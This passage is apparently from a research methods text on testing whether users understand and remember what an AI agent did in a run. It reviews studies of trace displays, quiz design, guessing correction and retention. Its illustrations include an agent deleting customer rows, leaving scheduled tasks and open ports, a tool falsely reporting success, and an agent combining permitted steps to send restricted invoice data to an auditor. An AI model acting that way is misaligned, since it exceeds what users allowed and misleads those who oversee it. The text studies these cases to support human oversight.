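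### How participants checked the run

Wu and colleagues also coded screen recordings to see what participants had looked at before judging the run. "Cross-checking" in the table means comparing sources, such as the prompt and the output, or the result of a rerun step and the final result.

| What participants checked | Correct with chat view only | Correct with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 0 of 3 | – |
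| Output only | 1 of 10 | – |
| Diagram only | – | 0 of 2 |
| Output and diagram, without comparing them | – | 4 of 8 |
| Output, with cross-checking | 6 of 10 | – |
| Output and diagram, with cross-checking | – | 11 of 13 |

Across both conditions, participants who cross-checked were right in 17 of 23 sessions (74%), and those who didn't were right in 5 of 23 (22%). Many of the others checked only that the output existed. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, one of them marked "fit", and assumed the run had worked. The participant compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry.

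These results don't establish that cross-checking causes better judgments, because nobody assigned participants to do it. Careful people may both cross-check more and judge better, and someone who has already noticed a problem has a reason to start comparing sources. The diagram also increased cross-checking only slightly, from 10 of 23 sessions to 13 of 23. A researcher could test whether cross-checking itself helps by instructing a random half of the participants to compare the result with the original request.

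Seventeen of the 20 participants said the diagram helped them review the agent's work, but it did not clearly help them with the next task. After each review, they adapted the run to a similar task by editing the diagram if they had it, or the old prompt if they didn't. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 without it, and the difference was not significant. Even a clear difference could have come from editing a diagram instead of a prompt, rather than from knowing the agent's steps.

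## Asking factual questions about the run

A user who leaves the deletion out of an account may have missed it, forgotten it, or thought it too trivial to mention. A direct question removes the third possibility, because the user has to answer even if the deletion seems trivial. It also tests everyone on the same facts. But a question can reveal part of the answer, and people who know nothing about the run will still get some questions right.

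### Writing the questions

Suppose the record of the ten-step spreadsheet run also shows that the agent installed the package because a charting command had failed, and that it sent the summary from the sales manager's own account. The table has one question for each kind of fact the manager might need.

| What it tests | Question | Correct answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | What did the agent do with customers who had no postcode? | Deleted them | Looked up the postcodes; moved them to another sheet; left them alone |
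| What it touched | What did the agent bring in from outside the company? | A package | A list of postcodes; a chart template; nothing |
| Order | Which came first, deleting customers or emailing the summary? | Deleting customers | Emailing the summary; it deleted no customers; it sent no email |
| Permission | Whose account did the agent send the summary from? | The manager's | Its own; a shared team account; it sent no email |
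| Trigger | What led the agent to install a package? | A charting command had failed | The manager asked for it; a web page recommended it; it installed no package |
| What remains | What will this run cause to happen next week? | The agent's task will run again | The team will get a reminder; the old file will return; nothing |

Each question has at least one option for users who think the event it asks about didn't happen, so the wording alone doesn't confirm that it did, though it still gives a strong hint. The question about the trigger lets users work out what the agent brought in from outside, so it has to come later, and users shouldn't be able to go back and change earlier answers.

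Before using the questions, the researcher should try them on people who have seen only the request. If most of them answer a question correctly, it doesn't test knowledge of the run. "Did the agent write a summary?" would fail this check, because the manager asked for one.

Permission questions may need facts from several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. A user could correctly answer that the auditor was an approved recipient and still miss the breach, so it is better to ask what the agent made the file from.

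A yes-or-no checklist of actions is quicker to write, but if every action on the list happened, someone who ticks them all gets full marks. About half of the items should therefore be false but plausible, such as saving a backup or filling in the missing postcodes. Guesses from people who saw only the request are a good source of false items.

### Correcting for guessing

If a user knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, the expected share of correct answers is

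p = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A user who gets 70% right with four options has a score, corrected for guessing, of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. With yes-or-no questions, the same 70% gives 0.40. If half the yes-or-no items are false, the corrected score equals the share of true items the user accepts minus the share of false items they accept. For example, a user who says yes to eight of ten true items and four of ten false ones gets 14 of 20 right, for a corrected score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

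People rarely guess blindly, though. A user who can rule out two of four options has an even chance of guessing right, so the formula gives them credit for answers they don't know. A user who firmly believes something false, such as that the agent always makes backups, can do worse than chance and score below zero.

The group that saw only the request provides a more realistic baseline. If that group averages 45%, the researcher can replace 1/m with 0.45, and the user with 70% scores (0.70 − 0.45)/0.55, or about 0.45. When two displays share the same questions and baseline, neither version of the correction changes which display did better, because the formula rescales every score in the same way. The correction matters for estimating how much people learned from the run, or for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

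### What people wanted to know after a run

Peng and Li designed their questions around what users said they couldn't find out. They interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38, from nontechnical users to developers who deploy agents, about OpenClaw. This agent can work on a user's own computer, and users extend it with add-ons called skills. The interviewers described two situations: installing a third-party skill and having the agent get a Python project running.

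Fourteen of the 16 participants had started using such agents because of urgency, pressure or other people's influence rather than after weighing the security risks. Twelve knew that skills might be risky but couldn't say concretely what a skill could do. One participant didn't know whether to picture a skill as "an extension, a script, or just a smarter prompt". Several thought an agent might touch files and passwords for online services, but didn't think of scheduled tasks or programs left running in the background.

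Interviewees also doubted that they could tell what an agent had changed. As one put it, "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed". Another worried less about one big mistake than about several small changes that would later make the computer behave differently for no obvious reason. Uninstalling the agent wouldn't reassure them, because it might have left packages, settings or a file of credentials behind.

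The interviewees wanted to check afterwards what the agent had done, not just get more warnings beforehand. Peng and Li had shown them sketches of a timeline, a list of modified items, a permission history and a summary of lasting changes, so their preference for these views partly reflects what they were shown. The doubts are also about imagined runs, and nobody tested whether the interviewees could work out what an agent had changed.

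Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, which displays five kinds of information about a finished run:

- a timeline that groups small operations into steps such as "install dependencies"
- a map of what the agent touched, including files, packages, web domains and accounts
- a permission history, with the tool and account behind each major step and whether the user had approved it
- the trigger for each action, such as the user's request, a skill's setup instructions or text on a web page
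- a summary of changes that remain after the run

### The AgentTrace test

Twelve other people, some more technical than others, tested AgentTrace on three invented runs. In one, the agent got a Python project running but also edited the computer's command-line settings. In another, it installed a skill that brought in outside downloads. In the third, it completed its task but left a network port open and a background process or scheduled task in place. Participants saw each run both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified text log. They answered factual questions, pointed out risky actions and said what they would inspect or undo.

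| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (out of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Clean-up plan (out of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Confidence in judging safety (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 5.4 |

With the summary and log, people noticed obvious actions such as installing packages, but often missed the edited settings and the open port. Their clean-up plans were vague, such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named the settings file or scheduled task that needed attention. The clean-up score is the most practical of the three because it measures whether people could act on what they had learned. Participants found the display of triggers the hardest to follow because they couldn't always distinguish the user's intent from a skill's setup steps or the agent's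 own planning.

These gains are large, but the study's design doesn't rule out several other explanations. AgentTrace was a mockup filled with event data modeled on real runs, so the test shows what people can learn from a display without errors. A working version would have to detect the background process and work out what triggered each action, and it would sometimes get these wrong.

Participants also saw every run twice, once with AgentTrace and once with the log. Someone who learned about the open port from AgentTrace could repeat the answer when using the log, and someone who started with the log already knew the questions when they reached AgentTrace. Peng and Li varied the order, which balances ordinary practice effects but doesn't correct for participants learning more from one display than the other. The repetition could have made the gap between the displays look smaller or larger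 than it was.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a test of VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's steps as a branching diagram. Each of the 20 participants saw ten excerpts from real sessions, five in VibeTrace and five as ordinary terminal logs, and never saw the same excerpt in both.

The AgentTrace questions also closely matched the display. One was whether the agent had left lasting changes, and one of the five panels listed lasting changes. The design also allowed risky steps to stand out, so some participants may have found risks by reading the highlights. Peng and Li counted only the risky actions that people caught, so someone who called every action risky would have scored five out of five.

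They don't report how many factual questions there were or how many options each had, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Their example questions are all about whether something happened. If every question was yes-or-no, correcting for guessing lowers the scores from 61.3% to 23% for people with the log and from 84.7% to 69% for people with AgentTrace. With four options, the corrected scores would be 48% and 80%. People learned more from AgentTrace either way, but if the questions were yes-or-no, people with the log knew very little.

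A smaller problem is that the p-values for the first three measures in the table don't match the reported test statistics. They are printed as .003, .005 and .002, but for 12 pairs of scores the test statistics correspond to about .01, .03 and .007. All three differences remain significant at the 5% level.

### More facts or a better layout

The simplified log may have lacked some facts that participants needed. If so, AgentTrace's advantage could come from containing more information rather than presenting it better. Hossain and colleagues separated the effects of information and presentation in a study of approval requests, where 80 volunteers decided whether an agent could take its next action. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

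| Display | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With the exact details of the action | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With the user's restrictions and a full log | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The displays in the first three rows contain progressively more information, and the one in the last row only rearranges it. Comprehension rose by almost 20 percentage points as Hossain and colleagues added information and by another five when they reorganized it. After adjustment for task type and other factors, the effect of the new layout was 5.1 points (95% interval −4.1 to 14.8), so it may have had no effect. AgentTrace's 23-point gain looks much more like the effect of adding information than of changing the layout.

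Layout may matter more in longer runs. The workflows in the approval study had at most 12 steps, whereas the 14 researchers who took part in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research runs that lasted 84 minutes on average and left behind about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. The study compared an ordinary log with a tree display. Both gave access to the full transcript, including directions the agent had considered and dropped. Participants often felt that these directions were invisible in the log, but could see them as branches in the tree. They gave the tree a median rating of 6.0 out of 7 for making the agent's decisions clear, and the log 3.8. Suh and colleagues collected ratings but did not score answers to factual questions, so we don't know how many of the dropped directions people missed.

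A researcher who wants to claim that a layout helps should put the same facts in both displays. Comparing a new display with a product's current summary is also reasonable, but that tests the content and layout together.

### Tests with the record open

When a colleague asks why a customer has vanished from the list, the sales manager can check the record. The useful measures are whether the manager finds the answer and how long it takes. This is a realistic task to test. Eight experienced users who tried VibeTrace on coding tasks typically looked for a particular part of the run, and Yan and colleagues concluded that people often want an answer to a specific question rather than the complete history.

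Asking users factual questions while they can search the record doesn't test their memory, because each question tells them what to look for. Someone who has never opened the record before can search it and answer everything correctly, so the score depends heavily on how easy the record is to search.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a display of the same name, which has an activity feed, a chart of how the agent spent its time, a list of files and a view of the commands it ran. Eight master's and doctoral students each examined two recorded runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the existing dashboard for the same agent. In one task, the agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Each task had two recordings, so the results didn't depend on a single odd run.

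Each run had 14 or 15 questions, with two or three on each of five topics: the agent's overall activity, how long things took, the files it produced, the commands it ran and what went wrong. Participants had five minutes to explore each display, and the quiz told them where to find the relevant information. This keeps unfamiliarity with the software from distorting the comparison, but also removes much of the work a user would normally have to do.

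Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = .023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = .031). One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%, so that participant accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The time saving is more convincing. Participants were faster on average with AgentGUI in all five topics, although the difference was significant only for questions about timing (59 seconds faster) and output files (74 seconds faster).

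Zhao and colleagues calculated the p-values by checking how often randomly swapping the labels "AgentGUI" and "dashboard" within each person's results would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With eight people, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about .008. The timing questions reached that minimum, so all eight participants were faster with AgentGUI. This is to be expected, since AgentGUI had a chart of the time spent, while the dashboard had only timestamps on individual messages.

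After the test, Zhao and colleagues also had to drop one question for everyone because it had no correct answer, and accept more answers to two others. With so few questions per topic, such changes can shift the results, so it is safer to find ambiguous questions in a pilot. If a question still needs re-marking, someone who can't see which display each answer came from should do it.

Yan and colleagues found an even larger difference in speed. Their participants averaged 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the terminal log. They also got 95% of the questions right with VibeTrace, compared with 76% with the log. But they answered only one question about each excerpt, so the test didn't require them to follow a whole run.

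Users sometimes do better in tests like these because the display shows them the answer. *ReTrace* (2025) tested displays of a language model's reasoning text, which the model writes before answering, on 18 people. When asked what percentage of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work, participants had a median error of 14.6 percentage points with the plain text and 0.3 with either of two diagrams, both of which displayed the percentage. Neither diagram labelled the step where the model became confident in its answer. Eleven people found that step with the plain text, 13 with one diagram and 8 with the other. Participants were also not significantly faster with the diagrams. Displaying the answers to common questions is useful, but researchers should report those questions separately from ones that require users to piece the answer together.

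Written answers reduce the problem of guessing but take more work to mark. *AgentStepper* (2026), which tests a tool for developers who build coding agents, gave 12 students and doctoral candidates 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run, with the record open. Some questions were simple, such as which packages the agent had installed. Others required participants to connect events, such as what feedback the agent got from its first test and how this influenced its next action. One researcher wrote an expected answer to each question, worth up to five points, and refined the marking scheme with a colleague. Every question counted equally toward the total, so naming the packages mattered as much as knowing whether the agent had finished its task. Because of the time limit, participants could score low either because they searched slowly or because they couldn't find the answers, which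 is a reason to record the time for each answer.

The median score on the 14 questions was 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with ordinary logs. When the same people looked for bugs in two other agents, they succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with AgentStepper and 2 of 12 with the logs. The groups were very small, but one of the bugs suggests why the results differed. A tool had reported changing a file that it had not changed. AgentStepper displayed the actual changes to the files, so its users could see that nothing had happened, while the log contained the false report of success. The 14 questions were about a different run, and questions can't measure this advantage if their answers are equally easy to find in both displays. Research on how people understand code has long used several kinds of test, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) lists recalling, tracing, debugging and extending code among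 them.

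## Testing what users retain after the record is closed

A record helps users only if they have it at hand and have a reason to check it. Two days after the spreadsheet clean-up, a colleague asks in a meeting why the team's summary has fewer customers than the last one, and the sales manager has to answer from memory. Such questions can also come much later. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) notes that journals may ask authors to declare AI use in manuscripts drafted before disclosure was required, and that courts may ask lawyers, months after a filing, which parts AI wrote.

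Users also need to remember a run if they have to continue the work without the agent, for example during an outage or because a file is confidential. A manager who doesn't know about the deleted rows could base next quarter's forecast on the shortened list. Finally, remembering a run helps users trace consequences that may appear later. If another customer disappears from the list the following week, a manager who doesn't know about the scheduled task may blame a colleague instead of checking the task.

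### Choices in designing the test

To close the record, the researcher has to close the spreadsheet and the sent-mail folder as well as the agent's window, because they also contain answers. Unlike an open-record test, this one is meant to test memory, so the objection that SAGAT relies on memory doesn't apply. After the questions, the researcher can reopen the spreadsheet and give users a new task to find out whether they can continue the work.

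The delay before the test should match the situation being studied. An hour may be enough for a meeting on the same day, but a weekly task needs a delay of about a week. Over several days, users may reopen the record, ask the agent what it did or hear about a problem from a colleague. The researcher should therefore withhold the record where possible, and ask users at the end of the test what they looked up or heard.

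People who expect a memory test may also take notes. To avoid this, a researcher can invite them to "a second session" without saying what it involves, as long as they have agreed to one. Some will not return in time. Zindulka and colleagues gave people 48 hours to complete their second session, and 6 of 200 missed the deadline.

Even a test on the same day needs an intervening task, because users may otherwise still have the last few steps in mind. Ten minutes of unrelated puzzles would be enough. A second agent run would be more realistic for people who use agents all day, and would show whether they mix up the two runs. But the researcher would then have to work out which run each wrong answer came from. Every group needs the same task.

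The questions should cover all three levels of awareness, as in these examples for the spreadsheet run.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: What happened | How many people did the agent email? | Three |
| 2: What it means | Can the team rely on the customer count in the summary? | No, it leaves out the 12 customers the agent deleted |
| 3: What follows | A colleague adds a customer without a postcode on Friday. What may happen to that row next week? | The scheduled task may delete it |

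A user may forget how many people got the email but remember that the customer count is wrong, so the researcher should report recall at each level separately. The researcher should also ask users to describe what the agent did in their own words before asking specific questions, because the questions contain hints.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) shows why the open account isn't enough on its own. In the study, 73 people described a time when delegating to an agent had gone wrong, and later said which failures in a set of scenarios they had experienced. The unaided accounts covered only 14 of 23 kinds of failure, and how often people mentioned a kind of failure had no relation to how many recognized it from experience (ρ = −0.06). Nobody mentioned what the study calls over-positivity, though 81% of those asked had experienced it. Since people were asked for a single experience, they may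 have picked the most striking one rather than forgotten the others, but the open accounts still gave a poor picture of what they had been through.

### Why an immediate test affects the next one

Recalling a fact makes it easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems* (Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) uses this effect to explain how a computer's help might weaken memory. A driver who uses GPS for every trip to the same place gets no practice at recalling the route.

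The same effect makes it hard to measure forgetting by testing people twice. A manager who answers a question about the missing postcodes right after the run has practiced recalling the deletion. The manager may also take the question as a sign that the deletion matters and think about it overnight. The manager's score the next day will then be higher than that of a manager who took no first test.

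In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), students solved three programming problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. They then answered ten open-ended questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers scored every answer without knowing which group the student was in. The analysis covered 55 students.

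| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Questions immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Same questions 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT group produced better code but could answer fewer questions about it. Surprisingly, neither group seems to have forgotten much in two days. The first test may have strengthened their memories. The students also knew a follow-up was coming, and some questions covered general programming concepts, which they had no particular reason to forget. The study can't separate these explanations.

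Repeating the questions is less of a problem for comparing the two groups, because both took the same tests. But the group that did better on the first test may have gained more from it, because people only get practice recalling what they still remember.

The cleanest solution is to randomly assign people to a test immediately after the run or a test the next day, so that nobody is tested twice, but this takes twice as many participants. An alternative that needs fewer people is to write two sets of questions of similar difficulty and give everyone one set immediately and the other a day later, with half getting the sets in the opposite order. The first test may still affect the second, because a question about the deletion may also remind users of the email. To measure the testing effect itself, a researcher could add a group that answers the same questions both times, then compare its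 second score with that of people tested only on the second day.

### Calculating how much people retain

The simplest measure of retention divides the delayed score by the immediate one:

share retained = delayed score / immediate score

If users average 0.80 immediately after the run and 0.56 a day later, they have retained 70% of their initial score (0.56/0.80). If different people took the two tests, this figure describes the group and doesn't measure how much any one person forgot.

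People can retain a high share of what they learned and still know little. Suppose users of a second display average 0.50 immediately and 0.45 a day later. They have retained 90%, but on the second day they know less than users of the first display, who score 0.56. Someone choosing between the displays should compare the delayed scores, and use the share retained to see how those scores came about.

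Guessing also inflates the share of knowledge retained. If the scores of 0.80 and 0.56 came from questions with four options, correcting for blind guessing lowers them to 0.73 and 0.41, and the share retained falls from 70% to 56%. If the questions were yes-or-no, the corrected scores are 0.60 and 0.12, and the share retained is only 20%.

### What people remember days after working with AI

No published study appears to have had people delegate a task to an agent, lose access to the record and answer questions about the run a day or more later. The closest evidence comes from people who worked with chatbots, where each exchange was short and the person took part in all of it.

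Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people suggest five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they had worked on it and, if so, whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with the chatbot's help.

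Participants recognized 87% of their own sentences, but also claimed to have worked on 27% of the unfamiliar ones. They claimed 18% of the unfamiliar sentences about new problems and 39% of those about problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had put a distinctive name in each of the second group to make it easy to reject. This is a good reason for a test about an agent's run to use false items from the same task.

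Participants often forgot who had done what. When they had produced both the idea and the sentence alone, they correctly identified the source of the idea 92% of the time. When the chatbot had helped with the idea but they had written the sentence themselves, they were right only 38% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so they mostly remembered the chatbot's ideas as their own. A manager who rewrites an agent's summary before it goes out may similarly remember having checked the numbers in it. If the user and the agent share the work, the test should also check whether the user remembers who took each step.

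An advantage on an immediate test may also disappear. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared people who used ChatGPT, Google or an electronic textbook. The ChatGPT and Google groups did better at first on tasks that tested knowledge and understanding, but three weeks later their scores had fallen to the textbook group's level. The benefit of a new way of explaining an agent's run could fade in the same way, and an immediate test would not reveal this.

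### A closed-record test with a coding agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* closed most of the record but tested people immediately. Fifty-four computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board and two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their code directly and let them accept or reject its changes. The others used a chatbot that gave only syntax help and short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The instructions did not mention a later test.

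The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered up to 12 questions that a language model had tailored to their own code. They could see only the snippets quoted in the questions.

| Task | Agent | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select names that appear in the code | 70% | 79% | .035 |
| Pick their own snippet from two equivalent ones | 59% | 96% | < .001 |
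| Identify what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% | .004 |
| Predict the effect of a change to the code | 74% | 75% | .92 |

Averaged over the four types, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. The groups differed most in recognizing their own code, where the agent group scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of this gap may come from how the question was built. A language model wrote the wrong snippet, so chatbot users could often rule it out because it didn't look like something they would write, while agent users had to choose between two machine-written snippets. That design doesn't explain the gap in knowing what a snippet was for.

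The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, perhaps because the questions were too easy or because agent users still understood how the website behaved. A test with only such questions would not have shown the difference between the groups. All of the questions were also about the finished code, so a student could get them all right without knowing which steps the agent took or what it tried and abandoned.

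Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, colored symbols and a reset button. They could see their own code but had only the chatbot for help. 16% had expected such a task. The two groups did about equally well, with an estimated difference of 4 percentage points in favor of the agent group (95% interval −16 to 24).

A statistical model suggests that two opposing effects canceled out. Agent users started with better code, which was associated with a gain of 18 points, but understood it less well, which was associated with a loss of 20 points. The model can't establish that poor understanding caused the loss, because other differences between students may have affected both. Still, the result shows why testing whether users can continue the work is a poor substitute for asking them questions about it, since they can succeed at the next task because the agent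 left good code.

### Low-effort use and comprehension

Within the agent group, students who put less effort into working with the agent tended to understand their code less well. The six who at some point accepted the agent's changes by typing the next prompt averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. This second group had also done better on a programming quiz beforehand (71% compared with 60%), but the association remained after adjusting for quiz scores.

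The evidence on prompting is weaker. The nine students who translated the requirements into technical terms averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements in. But 25 of the 27 agent users did some pasting, so the pasters' average is close to that of the whole group. *(Im)Paired Programming* describes the pasters as having the lowest comprehension, although the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged slightly less, at 64%. Asking for an explanation probably doesn't harm understanding, and students may ask for one when they are already lost. The other comparisons also call for caution, because students chose how to work and some appear in several categories.

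### Decision aids that left people knowing less

Rodriguez and colleagues tested what people learned while using two decision aids that gave advice but carried out no tasks. In one experiment, 526 people chose films with the help of a recommendation system. In the other, 529 people played a game in which they repeatedly shared a restaurant bill with two simulated friends. An adviser called the Dining Guru suggested whether to order the cheap dish or the expensive one. People in both experiments could do the task without the advice.

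Some participants got explanations of the advice, some could adjust how the aid worked, some got advice with random errors added, and others got a combination of these. Everyone took a knowledge test before and immediately after the task. The film test had 8 questions, such as which genre has the highest average rating, and the game test had 11, about prices, points and strategy. The table gives the estimated change in knowledge, roughly in standard deviations, compared with people who used a plain, accurate aid.

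| What the aid included | Films | Restaurant game |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| User control | −0.53 | −0.56 |
| Errors | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Explanations and control | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Explanations and errors | −0.19 | −0.61 |
| Control and errors | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| All three | −0.31 | −0.58 |

The plain aid did best in both experiments, although Rodriguez and colleagues had expected explanations, control and even errors to help people learn or keep what they knew. Each feature on its own had a significant negative effect, except for explanations in the film experiment, where the effect fell just short of significance (p = .088). Combining features usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

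These differences are relative to the plain aid, so they don't always mean people ended up knowing less than before. In the game, the average score rose from 73.5% to 77.3%, which means many people learned something, though less than they might have. In the film experiment, the average fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

One possible reason is that people assumed the aid displayed all the relevant information. Participants who could adjust the film recommender were much more likely to use it. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a horror fan who sees mostly horror films there may come to believe that horror is the highest-rated genre. Similarly, a manager who reads a detailed explanation of the agent's chart may assume that the explanation covers everything important in the run.

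Rodriguez and colleagues also suspect that explanations and controls make an aid look competent, so people pay less attention. As support, they cite an earlier version of the restaurant game that presented the aid as a tool rather than an agent, in which participants learned equally in every condition. But the two versions were tested in separate studies, which may have differed in other ways.

The experiments give reason not to assume that explanations improve memory, but they didn't test retained situation awareness. Participants answered questions about films and game strategy, not about what the aid had done, and did so within an hour or so of starting. Rodriguez and colleagues write about "knowledge retention", but they measured what people had learned by the end of the task, with no delay.

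### Keeping track of agents while doing something else

People often work on something else while an agent runs, so they have less to remember later. Two recent studies measured awareness in this situation, but neither tested what people knew after the run ended.

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people solve arithmetic problems while an agent, instructed to make two errors per column, filled in a spreadsheet. Sidekick shows the agent's status in a small window, which changes color when the agent gets into trouble. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick summarizes what it has done. The spreadsheets averaged 1.31 errors with Sidekick, 2.51 with an ordinary chat window, and 2.32 with a chat window and a small text display. With Sidekick, participants did not switch to the agent significantly more often or watch it for longer, but they rated themselves better able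 to notice errors in time.

This suggests that Sidekick made people more aware of problems as they arose. But a participant could correct a cell because the window had turned red, without knowing anything else about the run. Chang and colleagues did not ask participants what the agent had done.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 16 developers who supervised several coding agents at once, with and without a planning tool and a dashboard of the agents' progress. The developers rated their awareness from 1 to 7 after each 20-minute block.

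| Self-rated awareness | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| What each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |

The first two gains are large. The third was just short of significant after correction for multiple comparisons (q = .057). All three measure perceived understanding, and Long and colleagues note that they did not directly measure how well the developers understood the code.

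Some of the developers' comments suggest that the dashboard could make a run harder to remember. Two said that in their usual workflow, checking on each agent in turn reinforced their memory of what each was doing. Another described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". The testing effect would predict this, because a dashboard that is always up to date removes the need to recall anything. To test this, a researcher could close the dashboard, wait a day and ask the developers what each agent had changed.

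## Measuring whether explanations are used

A study of explanations has to record what people did with them, as well as their test scores. Suppose people who had a timeline of a run scored no better on a closed-record test than people who had only the agent's final message. The timeline may be unhelpful, or most people who had it may never have looked at it. A designer would fix these problems differently.

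### Five meanings of "used"

Studies count an explanation as used on the basis of anything from its being available to its changing a decision.

| What happened | Usual measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation was available | Product settings | People who never found it count as users |
| The screen displayed it | Log of what was in view | The panel may sit open while the user does something else |
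| The user opened it | Click log | A stray click counts, but reading a panel that opens by itself doesn't |
| The user attended to it | Time on view, eye tracking | A long look may mean confusion |
| It changed a check or a decision | Coded screen recordings, changed answers, the user citing it | The user might have checked anyway, or may have dropped a correct answer |

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, describes studies that recorded whether people accessed or skipped an explanation, how many types of explanation they accessed, or how long they spent on the explanations. None of these measures shows whether the explanation changed what anyone did.

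People don't always use the explanations they are shown. Sabouri and colleagues built a spreadsheet agent that paired every step with an explanation, but they counted only 10 of 16 participants as using the explanations. Only six used the display of formulas and data ranges.

An opening rate also depends on what the researcher divides the openings by. *Understanding User Behavior For Document Recommendation* (Xu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) analyzed visits by about 800,000 people in May 2019 to Microsoft's office.com, which recommended documents and gave a short reason for each, such as a colleague's comment on it. The researchers divided clicks by visits to get the click-through rate. They also calculated a "recognize rate": of the recommended documents that people went on to open, the share they opened from the recommendations rather than some other way. This was 73.4%. Documents recommended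 because of a colleague's comment had the highest click-through rate of any group and the lowest recognize rate.

Both rates count how often people opened documents. Nobody measured whether they read the reason displayed next to each one. In a two-week experiment, Xu and colleagues randomly chose which of four valid reasons to display. People clicked least when the reason was only that they had opened the document before, so the choice of reason affected behavior. But every document came with a reason, because the researchers worried that removing it would harm people's experience, so the experiment can't show whether giving a reason is better than giving none.

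Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention, but a short look can have several causes. In *More Human or More AI?* (2026), which tested ways of disclosing AI's role in news articles, people with more ChatGPT experience looked at the disclosures for less time, while people with higher AI literacy scores looked for longer. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice made people look more at the advice and less at the shift plan. The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan, but the data would look the same if people had neglected the plan because the advice sounded convincing.

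Researchers can code screen recordings to find out whether an explanation led to a check, as Wu and colleagues did when they noted who compared the diagram with the output. Asking people what helped them is easier, but their answers may not match their behavior. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 70 human resources employees and job seekers used a dashboard to judge whether a job-matching program was fair. Seven participants named a graph of possible causes as the most helpful part, but only two of them used it for its intended task.

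Logs of clicks, hovers and page visits didn't correlate with scores on a test of how well participants understood the dashboard. Verheyden and colleagues point out that someone may hover over an item out of curiosity or because they are lost. Total time on the task did predict who found the most disadvantaged group, but so much of the answer was visible on the screen that people could find that group without understanding the fairness scores.

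### From a click log to three scores

Suppose 20 sales managers each have an agent carry out the ten-step spreadsheet clean-up. A timeline should then appear with one closed entry per step, and clicking an entry displays the commands behind it. The timeline fails to load in four sessions. In 12 of the other 16, the manager opens at least one entry. The opening rate is 75% (12/16) among managers who could see the timeline and 60% (12/20) among all managers. A researcher studying users' choices needs the first rate, while someone deciding whether the product works needs both.

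One manager's log looks like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Timeline appears |
| 0:12 | Opens step 3 (removed duplicates) |
| 0:30 | Opens step 4 (deleted 12 rows), which closes step 3 |
| 0:42 | Opens step 7 (drew a chart), which closes step 4 |
| 1:02 | Opens step 9 (emailed the summary), which closes step 7 |
| 1:10 | Switches to the mail program |
| 4:10 | Returns to the timeline |
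| 4:16 | Closes step 9 |

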